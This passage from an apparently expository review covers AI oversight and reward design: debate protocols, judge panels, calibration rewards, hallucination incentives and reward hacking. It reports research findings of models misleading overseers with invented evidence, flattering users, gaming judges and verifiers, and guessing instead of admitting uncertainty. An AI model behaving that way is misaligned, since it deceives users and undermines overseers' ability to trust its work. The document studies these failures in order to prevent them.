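These judges gave hard verdicts, so the experiment doesn't test whether probabilities would have helped. A judge that accepts a critic's claims without checking them would probably move its probability in the same direction as its verdict. A developer could test for this before training, using a sample of problems with known answers.

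Finding a mistake and persuading a judge of it are also different skills. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics using true answers. A critic rewarded for reaching the correct verdict itself learned to recognize wrong solutions, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest the judge may have been too noisy or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

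### Panels of judges

Adding judges could reduce individual errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several language models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate.

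Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. People who started with low confidence benefited more from debate, and high-confidence judgments after debate were more reliable. Results for model judges varied. Without instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

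Carro and colleagues then formed panels of three to seven judges, who either voted independently or discussed the question first. Weighted voting, in which some votes count more than others, worked best for human panels. It raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, a gain only slightly larger than that of individual judges. No method significantly improved the accuracy of model panels, even with more judges.

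Shared mistakes could explain why. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 71% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Eight verdicts from one model are closer to the case where the judges share mistakes.

One way to weight votes is by stated confidence. Suppose one reviewer gives a program a 90% chance of working and two others each give it 40%. A majority vote rejects the program, but the average probability is 57%, just above the 50% needed to accept it. If the three judgments are calibrated and independent, and half of all programs work, Bayes' rule allows multiplying the odds of 9, 2/3 and 2/3, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

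This makes the panel sensitive to one overconfident member. A reviewer who says 99% contributes odds of 99 to 1. If such claims are right only 88% of the time, the odds should be about 7 to 1. To correct for this, a developer needs some cases with known answers.

Discussion can also destroy useful information. In panels of similar model judges, members of a correct minority abandoned their answers more often than members of an incorrect minority adopted the correct one. This happened even when the correct minority was more confident before the discussion. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Collecting probabilities before discussion would at least preserve a record of the minority's view.

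### Probabilities for each step of an argument

In all these experiments, the judges assessed each answer as a whole. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a theoretical protocol in which one debater gives probabilities for the individual steps. The protocol addresses arguments with a false step that neither debater can find.

For example, a debater might claim that an enormous number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so exactly one of the ten claims is false. A fast test can show both debaters that a factor exists, but finding it could take far more computation than either has. In older protocols, the honest opponent had to guess which range to dispute and would usually be wrong.

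The new protocol has a *prover*, who makes the argument, and an *estimator*, who gives probabilities. It works as follows.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover receives a small reward if its answer matches one drawn at random with that probability.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
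3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination using those probabilities and works out whether the claim above would be true. If the prover said "too low", it receives the result (1 or 0) minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the negative of this. If it said "about right", it receives nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
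5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a human judgment on something small enough to check takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the prover claims the database program works, and the estimator gives this a 60% chance. The prover says 60% is too low and names three requirements that would together guarantee the program works. The estimator gives each an independent 95% chance of being met, so the chance that all three are met is 0.95³, or about 86%. The prover therefore gains 0.26 on average, before any scaling, by exposing the inconsistency.

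The estimator could avoid this by giving each requirement an 84% chance, which brings the total back to about 60%. But if all three requirements are met, the prover can challenge the 84% for any one of them as too low. If a person then confirms that the requirement is met, the prover gains 0.16. Rewards also grow at each level to make up for earlier losses. The estimator can prevent such gains only by giving probabilities that are consistent with one another and with the human judgments at the end.

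In the example with prime numbers, the estimator gives the main claim a probability of zero and treats exactly one of the ten subclaims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. One false subclaim is enough to make the main claim false, so these probabilities are consistent, and each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If the prover can't tell which subclaim is false either, it can't gain on average by calling 90% too high or too low, so the estimator no longer has to find the factor.

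The estimator needs to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims here. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, each with a 90% probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The correct probability is zero, and the prover could exploit the difference.

The estimator's probabilities only need to be hard for the prover to distinguish from the truth. They can be wrong about individual claims, as long as the prover can't find a pattern in the errors and exploit it. This requirement is stronger than calibration. An estimator can be calibrated on average because its overconfidence about time zones and its underconfidence about duplicates cancel out, but a prover can still exploit that pattern.

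### What the protocol guarantees

The proof assumes that the problem can be broken down repeatedly until people can judge the pieces, and that their judgments of these pieces define what counts as true. It also assumes that, for at least most questions, an honest prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument. Finally, the argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim they support changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a constant that the protocol sets in advance.

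An argument from many studies can be stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug show that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favorable studies would leave an even split, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a claim that is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can add up to a 10% chance of error overall.

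For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the protocol has two main guarantees:

- An honest prover with a stable argument can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average reward to at most a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin.

A prover who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most about 80% of what an honest one is guaranteed, plus the margin. This holds even if the dishonest prover uses unstable arguments or subclaims that nobody can answer. If the assumptions hold with high enough probability and the prover chooses its strategy first, knowing that the estimator will respond as well as it can, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly. (An earlier version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which the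 revision of July 2026 corrected.)

Halving the margin η quadruples the bound on the estimator's computation, and each additional subclaim per level multiplies it by roughly eight. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, on a scale where the last round alone can give up to 1. Detecting a 5% error rate would require η to be around 0.00001. A training run would also have to distinguish this small difference from random variation in rewards. The proof shows that good strategies exist for both players, but not that reinforcement learning would find them.

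The protocol can also reject a true claim if the only arguments for it are unstable, because the estimator can then defeat an honest prover by giving the subclaims slightly low probabilities. This is a serious limitation for programs, since one bad line can break an otherwise correct program. The paper suggests that the prover could supply enough overlapping tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.

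## Whether graded feedback teaches honesty or agreement

Developers who hope that graded feedback will make models more honest about what they don't know are combining two proposals. Suppose a model submits the database program with the note "90% sure this works". A developer can *grade the model's confidence* by scoring the 90% once somebody knows whether the program works, or the reviewer can *convey their own confidence* by returning 0.6 instead of "correct".

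Overseers can score a model's stated confidence without giving graded verdicts, and they can give graded verdicts without asking the model for its confidence. If a model says it is 90% confident, a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is enough to compute a Brier penalty. A reviewer can also return a score of 0.6 to a model that never states any confidence. The best evidence that feedback can improve honesty comes from experiments that scored stated confidence using hard verdicts, where the developer already had the right answers.

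### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer therefore expects 0.3 points for guessing and none for answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, however unsure the model is. They argue that this helps explain why models keep hallucinating (stating plausible falsehoods) even after training meant to prevent it.

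A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model's answer is right with probability p, a guess is worth

p − L(1 − p)

on average. This is positive only when p is above L/(1 + L). It is Chow's rule again, except that the model abstains instead of the overseer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
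|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Models start making these errors before anyone grades their answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained on error-free text should still make up answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong before any further training. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but developers choose among training methods partly by benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

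Their proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This method lowered ordinary accuracy because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. When the questions stated the scoring, however, the method scored better than the unmodified model at every penalty.

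The models abstained more when told that errors carried a larger penalty, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unmodified models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty evidently does not replace training it to judge how likely it is to be right.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing on factual questions about law, health, software and other fields. Its hallucination rate is a model's wrong answers as a share of all its wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer would score close to 100%.

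| Model (autumn 2026) | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude Opus 5.5 figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Rates can change quickly. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

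These hallucination rates don't measure how much a model knows. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Opus answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Opus gave more correct answers, but Carbon had the higher net score because it gave far fewer wrong ones.

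Some headline rankings now include a penalty of this kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on this benchmark and 5% on avoiding hallucination. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions and would get 30% of the rest right by guessing. Guessing would raise its accuracy to 72% but its hallucination rate to 100%, so it would score 7.2 of the 15 available points. If it abstained instead, it would score 11, with 6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucination. The other 85% of the index comes from other tests, one of which is a revision of a benchmark that Kalai and colleagues list as giving no credit for "I don't know".

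### Training a model to state its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason about a question, give an answer and state a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Stating q = p maximizes this reward at p², so the model does best by choosing the answer with the highest p and reporting that probability, with no trade-off between accuracy and honesty.

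The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with a log score brings this problem back, even with the correctness term. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would earn 0. Damani and colleagues show that the Brier version avoids this because its penalty is bounded.

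They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Then they tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other benchmarks.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other benchmarks | Calibration error on other benchmarks |
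|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, a model's stated confidence was useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, it was more confident in the right answer only half the time, compared with 69% after RLCR. On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. But its error on unfamiliar benchmarks was still large, at 0.21, and a separate model trained to predict correctness came close to that figure. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

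A simpler approach rewards abstention directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-way reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. The average covers four factual benchmarks, including CRAG.

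| Training | CRAG: right / wrong / abstained | Average: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% / 43.5% / 7.7% | 37.7% / 54.1% / 8.2% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% / 39.5% / 0.2% | 52.2% / 47.7% / 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% / 19.4% / 24.0% | 44.4% / 18.8% / 36.8% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the arithmetic of guessing. The three-way reward reduced right answers by 7.8 points on average and wrong answers by 28.9 points. About a fifth of the additional abstentions therefore replaced answers that would have been right, well below the 50% at which this reward makes guessing worthwhile.

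The three-way reward also did better than supervised examples at teaching the model which questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues tried a supervised method that labels a question "I don't know" if the model fails all 256 attempts at it, then trains the model on those labels. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered 9.8% of questions correctly and 11.3% incorrectly after this training, compared with 18.6% correctly and 12.9% incorrectly after training with the three-way reward.

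The reward for abstaining sets the balance between missed answers and errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. With a fixed reward, the developer has to decide before training how confident the model must be to answer. A model that states a calibrated probability lets each user choose their own threshold, so a doctor could ignore any answer below 95% while a student reads all of them.

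### When the grader can be wrong

In all of these experiments, the training system knew the right answers. An overseer of a more capable model often doesn't.

Suppose the model has written the database program in an unusual style. Given everything the model knows, the program has a 90% chance of working. The reviewer distrusts the style and accepts such programs only 40% of the time. If the developer scores the model's stated probability q against the reviewer's verdict, the expected Brier penalty is

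(q − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6.

The 90% doesn't appear in this formula. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, while echoing the reviewer's 0.4 has an expected penalty of 0.24. The scoring rule is still proper, but it now rewards honest predictions of the reviewer's verdict, and changing the form of the feedback doesn't help.

| What the model's probability is scored against | Penalty for saying 0.9 | Penalty for saying 0.4 | Best report |
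|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program works | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| A verdict sampled at 40% | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| A soft label of 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| A verdict thresholded at 50% ("incorrect") | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.0 |

The soft label and the sampled verdict both penalize honesty by 0.25 relative to echoing the reviewer. A thresholded verdict is worse because it pushes the model past the reviewer's view to certainty that the program is broken.

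Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under a Brier score on annotators' votes, the best report is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer an answer. That suited their judges, but when the claim is about whether a program works, such training teaches the model to report popular opinion.

The damage affects the model's choice of answer as well as its stated confidence. Under RLCR with an overseer's verdicts, a model that reports the chance of acceptance as its confidence earns an expected reward equal to the square of that chance. For example, one answer to a medical question might be 90% likely to be true but accepted by the overseer only 40% of the time, while another is a common misconception that has a 5% chance of being true but is accepted 80% of the time. The first answer earns at most 0.16 on average, and the misconception earns 0.64 if the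 model claims to be 80% sure of it. Stating an honest 5% confidence in the misconception would earn only 0.08.

The three-way reward has a similar flaw. The true answer would earn 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a model would score higher by answering "I don't know" than by giving it. Yue and Vance's strict judge had this effect when it trained a model to stop naming capitals it could name correctly.

Honesty and agreement stop conflicting when, on every item, the chance of a positive verdict matches the probability of truth given everything the model knows. An overseer with access to the true outcome meets this condition, but one who is only calibrated does not. If a reviewer correctly gives programs a 60% chance of working but can't tell which ones work, training still penalizes a model that can tell and says so, just as it penalized the truthful student in the comparison with the simulator.

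Kong and colleagues give a condition that helps distinguish such cases from real overconfidence. Their method of correcting a stronger model with a calibrated weaker one guarantees an improvement only if no set of outcomes could make both of them calibrated. If the model says 0.95 for about 61% of the programs and 0.05 for the rest, its average is 0.6, the same as the reviewer's. Both can be calibrated, so the reviewer's 60% gives the developer no reason to change the model's probabilities, but using it as a training target would change them anyway.

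Random mistakes are easier to correct than mistakes that depend on the program. Suppose an overseer knows the truth but reverses 10% of verdicts at random. A model that is 90% confident then gets its best expected score by reporting 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a developer who knows the error rate can recover the original confidence as (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. No single correction works for a reviewer who distrusts an unusual style, because the error varies from program to program.

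A developer who can check some programs thoroughly can do better by scoring the model's stated confidence only on those programs. If experts settle a random quarter of the cases and the reviewer's verdicts score the rest, the model's best report is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4, or about 0.53, because the reviewer's verdicts still pull it down. Scoring confidence only on the checked quarter restores 0.9 as the best report. The reviewer's verdicts can still train other things, such as a separate prediction of what the reviewer will accept. This arrangement provides less training data for honesty, and it works only if the model also reports honestly on programs that nobody will check.

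### Agreement in human judgments

The calculation so far assumes that overseers are mistaken about the facts, but they may also prefer answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined human comparisons of the kind developers use in RLHF. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The researchers also tested the preference model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. When users stated a misconception, the model scored an agreeable answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did better.

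*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines overseers who lack the time to check a model's work. People had three to ten minutes to judge its answers about long stories or its solutions to programming problems. RLHF raised their approval of the work without making the work more correct. It also made them 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers about the stories and 18 points more likely to accept incorrect programs. The trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and its faulty programs became harder to read.

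These studies used older models, but the pressure they found has continued. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal holding sycophancy in check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, so training on such ratings would reinforce the behavior.

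A related bias penalizes honesty about uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. An answer given with 60% confidence can therefore score lower than the same answer stated with unwarranted certainty.

Sycophancy doesn't depend on graded feedback, since it also arises from hard verdicts such as thumbs-up ratings and pairwise choices. Graded labels wouldn't remove it either, because a small but consistent bias among annotators is enough to produce it. If 60% of annotators prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, training a model to match that preference using DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58.

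### When the overseer admits doubt

An overseer who states their confidence might make it easier for a model to correct them. Feedback such as "I lean toward rejecting this, but I'm only 55% sure" suggests that disagreement is less likely to be punished. But it could also encourage dishonest agreement, because it shows which way the overseer leans and that they may be unable to defend that view. Agreeing would then be an easy way to please them with little risk of being caught.

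The incentives depend on whether anyone ever checks who was right. Suppose an overseer leans toward an answer with confidence k, and the model is 90% sure that answer is wrong. If the overseer's probability sets the reward, the model gets k for agreeing and 1 − k for disagreeing. The reward for agreeing is higher whenever k is above one half, but the difference, 2k − 1, is only 0.1 at 55% confidence and 0.9 at 95%.

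Suppose experts check a random fraction s of the answers and reward the true ones. The truthful answer is right 90% of the time and the agreeable answer 10%, so the truthful answer gets 0.8 more reward on average when experts check. With graded feedback, the truthful answer therefore gets more reward overall when 0.8s exceeds (1 − s)(2k − 1). With thresholded verdicts, the overseer always rewards the favored answer in full, so 0.8s must exceed 1 − s.

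| Overseer's confidence in the mistaken view | Checks needed with graded rewards | Checks needed with thresholded verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11% | 56% |
| 75% | 38% | 56% |
| 95% | 53% | 56% |

Graded rewards, or verdicts sampled from them, therefore make it possible to encourage correction with much less checking where the overseer is unsure. If the model can also see how unsure the overseer is, it can immediately identify where disagreeing would lose little reward. But without any checks, the model still gets more reward on average by agreeing, even when the overseer leans only 55% toward an answer. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the model changes the overseer's mind, honestly or dishonestly.

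Experiments on finished models suggest that models are more likely to correct users who express doubt, but still sometimes defer to them. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, users suggested a wrong answer but said they really weren't sure, and accuracy still fell by as much as 27 percentage points. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, varied whether users' suggestions were correct and how confident the users sounded. The users' confidence played a large part in how strongly the suggestions affected the models.

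In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a user's wording on sycophancy. Models were much less sycophantic when users asked a question than when they stated a view, and the more certain the statement, the more sycophantic the models were. Asking a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy.

These results suggest that models defer less to hesitant users, which is evidence against the idea that they treat doubt mainly as a sign that agreement is safe. But the experiments varied what users wrote to models that had already finished training, so they can't show what a model would learn from thousands of rewards given by an overseer whose doubts it could read. Burns and colleagues' test suggests that such training could still teach agreement, because their student models learned to repeat a verdict in the question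 even though it came with "What do you think?"

The difference between questions and statements suggests that an overseer should express doubt by asking questions. An overseer who writes "I think this is probably broken, 60%" shows the model which answer would please them. Asking "What happens when a customer appears twice?" reveals the same gap in the overseer's understanding without giving the model a verdict to agree with.

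## Whether a graded score is easier to exploit

The general argument against graded scores is that they respond to changes too small to flip a verdict, and reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score. Some of what raises an overseer's confidence, such as neat presentation, is unrelated to quality, so a graded score gives the policy more chances to learn how to impress the overseer without improving its work.

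But a graded score also responds to real improvements too small to flip a verdict. Suppose fixing a bug raises a reviewer's confidence in a program by 0.10 and neater presentation raises it by 0.05. The graded reward is then twice as large for the fix. A thresholded verdict depends on the same confidence, so it can't distinguish the two any better. It rewards either change only if that change pushes the confidence past the cutoff.

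Wherever thresholding stops rewarding presentation, it also stops rewarding repairs. On balance, this helps when the program already works and needs no repairs, but hurts when the reviewer has passed a program with a subtle bug.

### Noise in the verdicts

If a reviewer's confidence varies from one reading to the next, small changes in its average can affect the chance of passing even under a hard verdict. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the confidence varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the average confidence from 0.55 to 0.60 raises the chance of passing from 69% to 84%, three times the rise in a graded reward equal to the confidence. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 raises the chance of passing by only about 0.1 percentage points. Hard verdicts therefore concentrate the pressure on borderline work, which an overseer of a more capable model may often face.

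Sampling hard verdicts from the reviewer's probability, rather than using the probability itself as the reward, leaves the incentives unchanged and only slows learning. Suppose a change raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.65. Training would need about 750 outputs with the change and 750 without it for the average rewards to differ by two standard errors. With graded rewards that have a standard deviation of 0.1 between readings, it would need about 32 of each. Sampling delays learning equally whether the increase comes from a bug fix or from presentation.

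Hard verdicts can also leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If a policy passes 5% of the time and the developer compares eight outputs per prompt, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time, and those groups produce no update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, therefore recommends continuous rewards in most cases. But it prefers measures that equal the goal, such as the overlap between a predicted region of an image and the true one. An overseer's confidence doesn't equal the goal, because it can rise while the work stays the same.

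### Experiments with both kinds of reward

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to make fewer factual errors. One of their rewards, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and measures the share that retrieved documents support. Another is a single hard verdict, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the documents and 0 otherwise. They also tried a model judge's rating of overall quality.

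| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating from 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| One verdict on the whole answer | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The hard verdict reduced errors slightly more than VeriScore did, and it largely avoided the damage VeriScore did to general helpfulness. But the two rewards also measure different things, so Chen and colleagues ran closer comparisons. When the same verifier rated factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a verdict, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. When they thresholded VeriScore at 0.5, the reward was still sensitive to style and made the policy less helpful.

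Rounding a biased score evidently doesn't remove the bias. A cutoff of 0.5 can also pass an answer with many unsupported claims, whereas under the successful verdict a single contradiction was enough to fail an answer. The policy still learned to exploit that verdict by giving less informative answers when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model.

Rounding did help in *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a companion chatbot for the company NatureSelect. A reward model estimated the probability that each reply was better than a reference reply. Rounding this probability to a verdict worked better than using it directly, and reward hacking began later. The researchers think that verdicts better match how people compare answers and are harder to exploit. The paper shows the comparison only as training curves, so the size of the benefit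 is hard to judge.

The same project also had trouble with hard verdicts from a second judge, which decided whether each reply sounded human. The version that saw only the reply was 90.8% accurate in tests but caused severe reward hacking. The version that also saw the conversation was 89.5% accurate, and Zhang and colleagues considered it the only usable one. A judge's accuracy on ordinary replies therefore poorly predicted how well it would hold up in training.

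Other work confirms that policies exploit hard verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used judges that marked each criterion on a rubric as met or unmet. Training against a weaker judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76% to 82% of the time, raised that judge's scores sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then leveled off. Using a judge with 92% agreement reduced the exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Adding up many such marks produces a partly graded score, so this isn't a pure test of hard verdicts. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rewards from a model-based verifier with rewards based on GPT-4o's judgments, and found that the GPT-4o rewards fell steeply near the end of training.

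Graded rewards don't prevent exploitation either. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes from a judge, and their solver still learned to fool it. Whether the judge's errors are random or systematic matters more than whether its scores are graded. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts of training with imperfect pass-or-fail verifiers. According to one, training tolerates the errors. Noise of up to 20% lowers performance by less than a point, and it affects how long training takes rather than the final result, provided the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones. According to the other, training amplifies reward hacking, and systematic errors can delay progress, stall it or cause a collapse. Both can be true because random errors average out over many outputs, while a policy can learn to produce the outputs that a verifier reliably misjudges.

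Overseers can't detect this problem from the reward alone. In the simulations of pass-or-fail training in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance rose while correctness eventually fell, because the training data didn't distinguish correct outputs from accepted mistakes. Audits of some outputs provide this information. When the audits covered more of the mistaken outputs at the start, the final policy produced them less often.

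### What each reward shape encourages

A developer can use a judge's probability directly as the reward, threshold it, or take its logarithm or logit. The table shows how much each reward increases for the same 15-point rise in probability, using natural logarithms.

| Rise in confidence | Threshold at 0.5 | Raw probability | Logarithm | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
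| 0.45 to 0.60 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.56 |

The threshold makes the policy work on borderline answers and ignore those almost certain to pass or fail. The raw probability rewards every point gained equally. The logarithm rewards a point most when the judge had nearly ruled the answer out, and the policy may gain that point by correcting the answer or merely by making it look less obviously wrong.

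The logit rewards extreme confidence. Raising the judge's probability from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to the reward, slightly more than the 1.59 for raising it from 0.45 to 0.80. A policy can therefore gain more by making the judge almost certain of an already convincing answer than by turning a probable failure into a probable success. If the answer was already right, this encourages overclaiming, such as dropping a justified caveat that leaves the judge in some doubt.

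Shapes also differ in how much they reward risk. Suppose one way of writing programs always gets a confidence of 0.60, while another gets 0.95 half the time and 0.25 otherwise, which also averages 0.60. The raw probability rewards both equally. The threshold favors the first, which always passes. The logarithm also favors the first, with an average of −0.51 against −0.72. The logit favors the second, by 0.92 to 0.41, so it would train a policy to accept frequent failures in exchange for occasional near-certainty.

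Arnesen and colleagues' debaters won most when the reward was raw confidence, but that comparison didn't measure the judge's accuracy, so the best reward for winning may not be the best for finding the truth. Where overclaiming is the main concern, a developer could cap the reward, for example by setting it equal to the raw probability up to a maximum of 0.80. This would preserve partial credit for weak programs without rewarding a rise from 0.80 to 0.95. But it would also remove the incentive to fix any subtle bugs that account for the reviewer's last 20% of doubt.

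### Why calibration doesn't survive optimization

Suppose a policy writes ten programs that are equally likely to work, and a judge estimates each one's chance of working with an independent random error. The errors are normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The program with the highest score is the one with the highest error, so a developer who picks it will overestimate its chance of working by about 0.15 on average. With 100 programs the overestimate grows to 0.25, and with 1,000 to 0.32.

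This is the *optimizer's curse*, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006), among others. When the options really do differ, the average overstatement is

(1 − h²) σκ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws, and h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If the programs' true chances vary as much as the judge's errors, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, then h² is 0.5 and σ is about 0.14. The best of ten scores about 0.22 above average, but only 0.11 of that is real. Choosing the highest score still helps, but by half as much as it seems to.

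Rescoring the winner solves the problem if the judge's errors are random, because the new error is as likely to be negative as positive. It doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees the same feature.

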